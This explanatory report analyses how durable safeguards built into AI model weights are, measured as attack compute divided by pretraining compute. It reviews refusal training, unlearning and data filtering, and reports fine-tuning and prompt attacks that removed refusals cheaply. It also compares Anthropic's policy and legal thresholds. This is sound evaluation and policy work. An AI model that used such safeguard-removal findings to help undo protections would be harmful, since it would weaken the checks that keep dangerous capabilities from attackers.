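# Measuring the durability of AI safeguards as a share of pretraining compute

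## Safeguards in model weights and the cost of undoing them

A safeguard in an AI model is a change to the model, or to the data it learns from, meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks such as making a biological weapon. Anyone who has a copy of the model can undo that change by training it further. Researchers call this tampering, a term that covers any change to the model's internals that removes a safeguard or adds a harmful capability. Tampering takes computation, which costs money, so developers can estimate the cost of removing a given safeguard from a given model. One proposal is to express that cost as a share of the model's original training cost.

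### Weights, training and access

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Even a small model today has billions of weights. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them needs only a modest amount of standard code to run the model.

Most of that learning happens in pretraining. The developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the text slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further, adjusting the same weights in the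 same way but with a much smaller and more selective set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw model into an assistant, a law firm might use it to improve legal drafting, and an attacker can use it to remove a safeguard.

The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers inside the chip. Pretraining compute is the number of FLOP in the main training run. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a figure that appears in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. (The similar term FLOPS often means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and not an amount of work.)

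What an attacker can do depends on who holds the weights. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then screen requests and answers, ban abusive users and fix faults for all users at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted copy, which gives attackers a way to tamper with the model without holding its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers removed a closed model's protections this way, but adds that doing so is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

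An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer need not publish the training data or code, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released. Attackers could also obtain a closed model's weights through theft or a leak. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

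Stolen models and open-weight models pose the same problem for the durability of safeguards. The attacker runs the model on hardware they choose, where the developer's external filters are either absent or can be "trivially disabled", as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights.

### Three kinds of safeguard

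In refusal training, the most familiar safeguard built into model weights, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge largely in place, so an attacker only has to train it to comply again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites one team that removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of compute, and another that needed roughly a hundred training examples. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as part of deciding whether to release it. Additional training that rewarded compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without making the model worse at answering difficult science questions.

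Unlearning targets the capability itself by training a finished model to lose, or at least suppress, what it knows about a dangerous subject while keeping the rest. In one well-known method, circuit breaking, training pushes the internal activity that harmful text triggers into directions unrelated to the original ones, and keeps the activity for harmless text unchanged. The standard test is relearning, in which researchers fine-tune the model on the withheld subject and measure how much knowledge returns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still judges methods this way, by accuracy on the withheld subject after the attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning had regularly undone leading methods within dozens of steps, and that even the best had withstood only several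 hundred when attacked by someone other than their inventors. Such quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more thorough method, distillation, which trains a blank student model on the unlearned model's outputs. The student resists relearning much better, but the developer has to train a model from scratch, or do part of that training if a partly erased copy of the original is an adequate starting point.

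In data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining begins, so the model never learns the subject and an attacker has to teach it from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents and, in one version, a small classifier to recheck them. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with unlearning-type safeguards. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems to help with knowledge much more than with habits such as toxic language or willingness to comply. Its effect also depends on how it is done. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its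 biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as a comparable one without that halving.

### Why the question is one of cost

None of these safeguards can be permanent once an attacker has the weights. Training put each safeguard into the weights, and more training can remove it. The attacker can also train the model and could, at the extreme, repeat the developer's work with the missing material put back. The attacker works in private, can try as often as money allows, and has a copy that the developer can't later repair. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can at most hope to make the job sufficiently onerous.

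A safeguard is durable against a given attacker if its circumvention cost is higher than the attacker budget. The circumvention cost is the cost of the cheapest known way to recover the capability that the safeguard withholds, and the attacker budget is the most that an evaluator assumes the attacker will spend. In their tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but without the expertise and compute to build a comparable model from scratch.

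By definition, the circumvention cost depends on which attacks are known, so a cleverer attack can lower it at any time. A discovery can raise it only by showing that an earlier attack did not really work. A defender who has tried only a few attacks will therefore tend to overestimate durability.

### The units in use

Researchers have reported the size of attacks in at least six units, and each leaves something out.

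| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning steps | Updates to the weights | How much text goes into each update; the size of the model |
| Examples | Separate training texts or question-and-answer pairs | Their length; how many times the attacker goes through them |
| Tokens | Word fragments that the model processes in training | The size of the model |
| GPU-hours | Time on the chips | Which chip, and how busy it was |
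| Dollars | Usually the price of chip time | When and where the attacker rented it; often data and labour |
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | Prices, data, skill and failed attempts |

Papers on tamper resistance often measure attacks in training steps, which are the hardest unit to compare. Suppose two teams each report that their safeguard gave way after 1,000 steps. The first team trained a model with 1 billion weights, using a batch size of 4 texts per step. At 500 tokens per text, that makes 2 million tokens in all. The second team trained a model with 10 billion weights on 64 such texts per step, or 32 million tokens in all. The second attack used 16 times as many tokens, and each token took about 10 times as much computation, because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The second attack therefore took around 160 times as much computation as the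 first for the same number of steps. If the second team had cut its batch size from 64 to 4, the same 32 million tokens would have taken 16,000 steps, and its safeguard might have looked far stronger without any change to it.

Published attacks are also hard to compare by step count. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest settings in ten earlier papers on fine-tuning attacks and found batch sizes from 1 to 128. One of those papers trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, or 3,000 examples in total. Another stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, so it may have processed as many as 64,000 examples. The first attack ran for six times as many steps but may have processed only about a twentieth as much text.

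Even for the same model, pretraining steps and attack steps are not comparable. In the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, each pretraining step used about 4.2 million tokens, 128 times as many as the roughly 33,000 in each attack step. A count in the thousands can also make an attack seem larger than it is. Casper and colleagues observe that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

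*TamperBench* (2026) addresses the lack of a systematic framework for measuring tamper resistance with a toolkit that runs nine tampering attacks against 21 open-weight models. Running the same attacks on every model makes the results easier to compare, but readers still need a way to tell whether an attack took a large or small amount of work for the model in question.

### The cost ratio

The cost ratio supplies such a scale by setting the attack against the training that produced the model:

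cost ratio = circumvention cost ÷ pretraining cost

Attack compute and pretraining compute must be measured in the same unit. If pretraining took 10^24 FLOP and the known attack that needs the least compute takes 10^21 FLOP, the ratio of attack compute to pretraining compute is 0.1%.

The measure is appealing partly because it has no units. Dividing FLOP by FLOP, or dollars by dollars, gives a plain number that readers can understand without knowing the batch size or the price of a chip.

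Measuring an attack as a share of pretraining compute also allows comparison between models of different sizes. A larger model needs more compute for each token of an attack, but it also needed more for each token of pretraining, in about the same proportion. Suppose that the smaller model in the invented example was trained on 20 billion tokens and the larger on 200 billion. The attack then takes 0.01% of pretraining compute for the smaller model and 0.016% for the larger. The two safeguards are fairly close by this measure, whereas they would look identical if measured in steps and 160-fold apart if measured in total computation. A single threshold, such as 1% of pretraining compute, can therefore apply to both models.

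Finally, the scale has a natural upper mark. At 100%, undoing the safeguard takes as much compute as the original pretraining did, so an attacker would do as well to train a new model without it. A step count has no such reference point, and nobody can say in the abstract whether 10,000 steps is a lot. On the percentage scale, a safeguard at 50% would be remarkably strong, while one at 0.01% adds almost nothing to the difficulty of building the model.

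Attackers pay in dollars, however, so they may be unable to afford a tiny fraction of a very expensive training run but easily able to afford a large fraction of a cheap one. They also have other options, such as downloading a different model or distilling one, whose cost may have little to do with what the original developer spent.

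## Budgets already proposed as a share of training cost

An evaluator using the cost ratio has to decide how high it should be. People have already proposed figures that seem to answer this, from 1% to a third of training cost. The lower figures come from an AI company and from researchers estimating what attackers might spend. The higher ones come from legislators and officials, who needed a rule for when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility.

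### Anthropic's 1% rule

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to match its precautions to what its models could do. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models dangerous enough to need much stricter protections, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached that level before those protections were ready.

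Anthropic (2023) counted a model as ASL-3 if it had either of two dangerous abilities, or could gain one through further post-training work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". The first was giving substantial help to someone planning a catastrophe, compared with what that person could do with search engines and textbooks. The second was an early capacity to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic defined as success on half of a set of test tasks. Post-training techniques meant the best known ways of drawing out a model's abilities (elicitation), including fine-tuning, careful prompting, access to tools, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps.

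Anthropic included the 1% budget because a thief who had the weights could fine-tune them. It wanted the classification to reflect the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of what the model had learned to refuse. Refusal training, it wrote, "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away within the specified 1% of training cost", so such training could not lower a model's level. Even without the 1% budget, refusal training could not have lowered the level, because a model counted as ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of its training, including the stage before it learned to refuse.

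Anthropic wrote the rule as a test of models, but the rule also implied a threshold for safeguards. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training, so 1% is $5 million. If the cheapest known way to get the model's help with a biological weapon costs $50,000, the model is ASL-3. If filtering the relevant biology out of the training data raises that cost to $8 million, or 1.6% of the training cost, the model stays below ASL-3, at least on that ground. A higher percentage would have made the rule stricter, since more models would have counted as dangerous.

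Anthropic gave no argument for choosing 1%, though it explained several other numbers in the same policy. Evaluators could spend up to about $1,000 on each attempt at a test task because that was roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time. Anthropic set the pass rate at 50% to be cautious. It also wanted a sixfold margin in compute between a model that triggered the alarm and a dangerous one, because it planned to test after every fourfold increase and might overshoot.

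The remark about refusal training gives some reason not to set the budget below 1%, since a budget too small to remove refusals would have missed the easiest attack. But a much smaller budget would have been enough for that. As the previous section noted, one team removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. The policy also doesn't explain why the budget shouldn't be higher, given that a thief who stole a $500 million model might spend more than $5 million on it. Anthropic may have chosen 1% partly for convenience, because it had to carry out the elicitation itself, repeatedly, and a company can spend 1% of a training budget on tests without much affecting its plans.

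The rule's units were also unclear. "Total training cost" could mean the price of chip time in the main run, or it could also include staff, data and failed experiments, which would make the 1% a larger sum. Anthropic later described the same provision as 1% of compute. Measuring in dollars and measuring in compute can give very different results, because several of the techniques the rule listed use hardly any training compute. For example, an expert who spends a month writing prompts and scaffolding may cost $20,000 but add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

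Anthropic also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline against which it judged danger, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer excuses its own model by pointing to the others. A model could therefore be ASL-3 even if an attacker could download something equally dangerous elsewhere. This suits a company deciding how to guard its own weights, but it means the 1% did not measure how much an attacker would gain from having those weights.

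The policy had a separate and in some ways harsher test for models that outsiders could fine-tune. If Anthropic released an ASL-3 model's weights or offered fine-tuning as a service, expert testers had to be allowed to use that access, and the model passed only if they found no practically important way to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least dozens of hours per topic, but set no limit on the compute an attack could use. It warned that a model with public weights might be unable to pass.

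### How the 1% disappeared

The rule lasted just under 13 months. In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped both the 1% figure and the sixfold margin, and the list of changes at the end of the document includes the two together. Anthropic explained that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. The company would now try to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and estimate informally how further progress might change the results.

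Anthropic described the new attacker budget in words. Its researchers had to show that, with enough resources to extrapolate to a realistic attacker, they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. They had to assume that the weights could be stolen and test versions of the model without refusal training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They only had to consider techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", which excluded any that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom-built infrastructure. For weapons, Anthropic also specified attackers with funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start.

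Describing the attacker has some advantages over setting a percentage: the description covers time and skill, which the 1% did not mention, and the attacker's assumed budget doesn't grow just because the developer spent more on training. However, a description is much harder to check from outside. An auditor with access to the accounts could establish whether Anthropic had spent 1% of a model's training cost on elicitation, but would have trouble deciding whether a "moderately resourced group" has $100,000 or $10 million.

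Anthropic wanted some headroom in case someone stole a model and improved it in the months after testing, but acknowledged that such improvements were very difficult to estimate. Because it had no metric for how much elicitation methods had advanced, it used elapsed time instead and required a full reassessment after six months.

The company also reviewed how well it had followed the first version and listed four shortfalls on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). None was a failure to spend the 1%, but one was that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it answer many times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. Still, a budget does little to ensure that testers find the best attack within it. Neither of these techniques needs any training,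 so evaluators could spend the whole 1% on fine-tuning, overlook a simple technique like these, and conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

Later revisions moved further from the attack that the 1% was meant to cover, in which a thief fine-tunes a stolen model. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders against whom it promised to protect its weights. It explained that its main weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was less likely to come about through theft than through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's refusals. Someone who finds a jailbreak does not need the weights and spends nothing on training.

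Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The April revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot promise to follow alone. When a model could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of weapon, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more dangerous by using it or stealing its weights. When a model could help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons, the argument should also cover "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", including those who have modified stolen weights. Neither recommendation quantifies the attacker's resources, in dollars or as a share of training cost.

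For those stronger attackers, Anthropic expected that developers would need security roughly equal to SL4, a demanding level on the scale that the research organisation RAND devised for keeping model weights out of attackers' hands. The July 2026 version still lists the 1% among past changes, as one of the specifics that Anthropic gave up in 2024. According to an appendix, Anthropic made the broader shift because it had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to set out what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address.

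### Budgets for different attackers

A relative budget also came up in a 2024 informal online exchange about defences that make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. One participant asked how large an attack such defences should withstand, since a recent one had been tested against only a single pass through 10,000 training examples. The participant thought the budget should be at least $1 million, and might need to be much larger, for attacks by hobbyists and open-source developers who wanted to strip the refusals from a model. For attacks by China or a large terrorist group, the participant thought it should be closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch. The participant saw no promising way to defend against this second group, even by making the model hard to fine-tune for any purpose.

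These figures came without a calculation and are consistent only for expensive models. If training from scratch costs $500 million, the range for a state is $5 million to $50 million, above the hobbyists' $1 million. At $100 million, the bottom of the state's range equals the hobbyists' minimum. At $10 million, the state has $100,000 to $1 million, which is at most the hobbyists' minimum and possibly a tenth of it, even though a government's resources don't depend on what a model cost to train. The percentages make more sense as a rough statement about very costly models, for which even a well-funded attacker might want to spend much less than the developer did.

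At the top of the range, a state able to spend 10% of the price of a leading model could perhaps spend all of it, and then the durability of someone else's safeguard hardly matters. The researcher whose defence had prompted the question conceded that it would not affect groups with enough money to train their own model, that the tests so far had been very small, and that how the strength of a defence relates to the budget needed to overcome it was still an open question. Even so, the researcher thought it worthwhile to stop attackers at every budget below the cost of training from scratch, a goal related to what other researchers call task blocking.

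The researcher's other reply concerned a world in which leading models cost billions or trillions of dollars and governments can detect large training runs. A group might then have the money to train its own model but be unable to do so unnoticed. If undoing a safeguard took nearly as much computation as training from scratch, governments could detect that attack too.

The argument gives a reason for wanting a very durable safeguard, but the threshold it implies is an absolute amount of compute. It can be converted to a share of training compute only when the size of the original run is known. Suppose regulators can detect any run above 10^26 FLOP. For a model that took 10^28 FLOP to train, a safeguard with a cost ratio of just over 1% would already make the attack detectable. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, even a ratio of 100% would not, because the attacker could repeat the entire training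 run without crossing the threshold. The argument also assumes that the attacker cannot split the work among several smaller runs or carry it out in a country that does not monitor training runs.

### Legal thresholds for modified models

Company safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The legislation did not adopt Anthropic's 1% figure. Where lawmakers and officials have used a share of training compute, they have used a much larger one, and for another purpose.

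State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The duty extended to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions, including those that other people made.

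Open-source developers objected that a company releasing its weights would be responsible for whatever anyone later did with them, however heavily they changed the model. Under amendments to the bill in June 2024, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computation used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative, and the original developer was not responsible for it.

By August, the bill had replaced that threshold with a fixed amount of 3×10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model beyond both figures became a developer with duties of their own. Wiener's office presented the $10 million as protection for start-ups, since a company that spent less on fine-tuning would have no obligations under the bill. A fixed amount is also easier to apply, because a start-up knows how much computation it has used but may be unable to calculate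 a quarter of the original run's total if the developer has kept that secret.

The final figures look like rounded fractions of the bill's main thresholds, 30% of 10^26 operations and 10% of $100 million. They do not quite match, because if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost $30 million. A fine-tuner would have passed the $10 million mark long before the compute mark, so the dollar figure would have decided cases only after computation had become about three times cheaper. The drafters treated the numbers as provisional and would have let a state agency replace them from 2027.

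None of them took effect. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected to regulating models by their cost and size, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not discuss whether 25% or 3×10^25 operations was the right place to divide responsibility. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, has no comparable dividing line. It counts later fine-tuning towards the total of 10^26 operations that brings a model under the law.

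The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and having a policy on copyright. The Act left it unclear when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider too, so the European Commission set a relative threshold in guidelines of July 2025. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Its duties are then mostly limited to the modification, for example to documenting the new training data. If the original model is in the Act's most capable class, models with "systemic risk", the company also takes on the heavier duties for that class.

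The Commission anticipated that many companies would not know how much compute the original model took to train. If they cannot find or estimate this figure, they use one third of a threshold from elsewhere in the EU rules. For a model with systemic risk that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which gives about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models it is 10^23, which gives about 3.3×10^22. The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, a company that knows this would become a provider at about 1.7×10^26 under the main rule. A company that does not know it would become a provider at about 3.3×10^24, which is less than 1% of the original training compute.

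The Commission did give a reason for having a compute threshold. It wanted to catch modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it treated the amount of compute as a usable sign of such a change. It called the criterion indicative and expected few modifications to meet it at first, and more as companies spent more on fine-tuning. This explains why the share should be large, but not why it should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

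### Legal thresholds read as tests of durability

Because the company, the researchers and the lawmakers all used training cost as a yardstick, the table puts their numbers on one scale for two invented models. Where a proposal referred to cost, the table treats cost as proportional to computation.

| Proposal | Purpose | Original took 10^26 FLOP | Original took 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: 1% | Elicitation that evaluators must allow for | 10^24 | 10^25 |
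| Online exchange, 2024: 1% to 10% | Assumed spending by a state or large terrorist group | 10^24 to 10^25 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| SB 1047, June 2024: 25% | End of the original developer's responsibility | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 |
| SB 1047, final text: 3×10^25, and $10 million | Fine-tuner becomes a developer | 3×10^25 (30%) | 3×10^25 (3%) |
| EU guidelines, 2025: one third | Modifier becomes a provider | 3.3×10^25 | 3.3×10^26 |
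| EU fallback for models with systemic risk | The same, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3×10^24 (3.3%) | 3.3×10^24 (0.33%) |

The attacker budgets are predictions about behaviour, so a 1% budget is too low if attackers turn out to spend 5% of training cost. The legal figures allocate duties, so a legislature can lower the threshold to place more of the burden on fine-tuners without changing its view of what attackers will do.

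Removing a safeguard can make a model far more dangerous with very little computation. Someone who strips the refusals from an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars uses far less than a third of the model's training compute, and so does not become a provider under the Commission's compute criterion. A compute threshold reasonably spares small businesses paperwork meant for large developers, but it is poor at detecting tampering.

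SB 1047 came closer to a rule about durability. The original developer remained responsible for derivatives below the threshold, so a company that released its weights would have had to consider attackers using up to a quarter of the original compute or, in a later version of the bill, up to 3×10^25 operations. The bill required only reasonable care, not safeguards that would survive every attack of that size. Hardly any open-weight model could have met that stricter requirement, because fine-tuning quickly undoes refusal training.

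Showing that a safeguard meets any of these percentages would also be expensive, because an evaluator has to mount attacks that use the whole budget. For a model that cost $500 million to train, one full-length attack would cost $5 million at Anthropic's 1%, $50 million at 10% and about $167 million at the Commission's one third. One attack would not be enough, because it can fail simply because the evaluator chose poor data or settings. Ten attacks at the one-third level would cost more than three times as much as training the model. A regulator applying the one-third rule avoids this expense because it only has to add up the computation a company has used.

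## Calculating the ratio for a given model and attack

The ratio requires estimates of pretraining compute and attack compute. Estimating pretraining compute is mostly arithmetic, although choices about what to include can change the result by a factor of ten or more. Attack compute is harder to estimate because it depends on what the evaluator counts as success and how thoroughly they searched.

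### Estimating pretraining compute

The standard estimate is:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the token count includes repeats. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, training starts with a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and on each layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations, for a total of 6.

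By this formula, a model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6×10^22 FLOP.

The formula omits some computation. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text, because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models it considered. Some researchers also leave out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) does this, and applies one formula to every run because the true count varies with the software. This choice matters for small models. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 380 million of the 596 million parameters in Qwen3-0.6B belong to the main processing blocks. Counting only those would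 lower the estimate by more than a third.

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the training run achieved. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 6×10^22 FLOP would take about 8.7 days. Calculating compute from the number of chips and days, but assuming full utilisation, would give 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5 times the actual figure. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) describes the opposite error, where dividing an operation count by the chips'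 peak speed underestimates the training time.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses both methods. An evaluator with the data for both can check one against the other. Outsiders often lack the data for either, so the European Commission needed a fallback for its one-third rule.

The same formula gives the cost of fine-tuning. If an attack updates every weight, it takes about 6 × parameters × attack tokens, so the parameters cancel:

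cost ratio ≈ attack tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

An attack that adjusts only a small part of the model takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, because the algorithm can skip calculating gradients for the weights that stay fixed. Some training runs take about 8, because the software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. An evaluator can count these repeated calculations or leave them out, but should do the same for both the attack and the original training.

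### What to include in the denominator

Since the ratio depends on pretraining tokens, a developer can lower it by training for longer. Take a model with 1 billion parameters and an attack that uses 200 million tokens, or 1.2×10^18 FLOP. If the developer trained the model on 20 billion tokens, the ratio is 1%. With 2 trillion training tokens, and an attack that still needs 200 million, the ratio is 0.01%, even though the attack uses the same amount of compute. Developers often train small models for a long time because small models are cheap to run, so their safeguards will tend to look weak on this measure.

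Sakamoto and colleagues estimated that undoing a lock they had built into Qwen3-0.6B would take at least 7.5×10^18 FLOP. They described this as about a fifth of a compute-optimal pretraining budget, meaning the amount of training that makes the best use of compute for a model of that size. However, they pretrained their own models, including one of about the same size, on 140 billion tokens. For a model of that size, the standard formula gives about 5×10^20 FLOP, and the attack estimate is 1.5% of that. Neither percentage is the ratio for Qwen3-0.6B itself, which another developer had pretrained.

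A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. For such a model, the formula uses the number of these active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies. Training a model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6×10^23 FLOP. Using the total instead would give 6×10^24 FLOP, and the ratio would be ten times too low if the attack estimate used active parameters. FLOP also understate the difficulty of attacking such a model, because the attacker needs enough memory to hold all 100 billion parameters.

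Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model writes many answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to write each answer, another to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and a full training pass to update the weights, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter per token, against 6 in pretraining. Pretraining compute as defined here excludes reinforcement learning, which can be large. If pretraining took 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning another 5×10^23, an attack of 3×10^21 FLOP equals 0.3% of pretraining or 0.2% of the two combined. An attacker who removes the model's refusals may keep most of what reinforcement learning added, which is a good reason to state the combined figure as well.

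Generating synthetic data, which is text that another model has written, takes additional compute of about 2 operations per generator parameter for each token. A generator with 100 billion parameters takes 2×10^23 FLOP to write 1 trillion tokens, more than three times the 6×10^22 FLOP it takes to train a 10-billion-parameter model on that text. Any text that the developer generated and threw away adds to the generation compute.

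Distillation causes the largest swings. Suppose a student model with 2 billion parameters trains on 500 billion tokens, which takes 6×10^21 FLOP. Its teacher has 50 billion parameters and must process the same tokens to supply the outputs that the student learns from, which takes 5×10^22. The teacher's own pretraining, on 10 trillion tokens, took 3×10^24. An attack on the student that takes 6×10^19 FLOP can then have any of these ratios:

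| Compute in the denominator | FLOP | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6×10^21 | 1% |
| Plus the teacher's outputs | 5.6×10^22 | 0.11% |
| Plus the teacher's own pretraining | 3.06×10^24 | 0.002% |

Leaving out the teacher's training compute makes the safeguard look 500 times stronger than including all of it. The student's run alone fits the definition of pretraining compute, but a reader who sees only the 1% figure could easily conclude that building such a model from scratch takes just 100 times as much compute as the attack.

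The developer's failed runs and preliminary experiments raise a similar problem. If they used four times as much compute as the main run, including them in the denominator would cut the ratio to a fifth. The main run alone is the better denominator if the numerator is a single successful attack. If the evaluator adds the attacker's failures to the numerator, there is a case for adding the developer's failures to the denominator.

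### Measuring the compute of an attack

For most open-weight models, nobody has published an attack figure. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that their developers were comprehensively testing what the models could do without safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release.

Attacks that use only prompts, with no fine-tuning, can also be measured in FLOP. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) added up the compute of the forward passes through the target model, through a second model that judges whether the answer is harmful, and, for one attack, through a third model that rewrites the prompt. For an attack that needed backward passes, they counted each one as at least twice the compute of a forward pass. They then calculated the average compute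 an attack needed to succeed on half the test prompts.

Measuring compute distinguishes attacks that have the same success rate. All three attacks tested against the base version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on every prompt within ten attempts, but reaching the halfway point took 9.2 trillion operations with the least compute-intensive attack and 59.3 trillion with the most. Another comparison shows why an evaluator needs the attack that takes the least compute and not an average. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was harder to break than the ordinary version with two of the attacks but easier with the third, which took a lot of compute against both. The least compute-intensive attack took 21.2 trillion operations on the ordinary version and 24.5 trillion on the version with extra training. Circumvention cost is defined by this minimum, so the extra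 training raised it by about 16%.

An attacker has to repeat a prompt attack with every request but needs to fine-tune a model only once. A fine-tuning attack of 10^18 FLOP uses as much compute as about 40,000 prompt attacks at 24.5 trillion operations each. Prompting therefore takes far less compute for someone with a single question, while fine-tuning takes far less for someone who wants to run an unguarded model all year. Sakamoto and colleagues add that one attacker can do the fine-tuning and pass the result on, so others don't have to repeat it.

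### Deciding when an attack has succeeded

The cost of an attack depends on how much of the withheld capability it must recover. Sakamoto and colleagues define the cost of reaching a given level of performance as the lowest cost of any strategy that reaches it. A higher target never lowers this cost and sometimes raises it abruptly.

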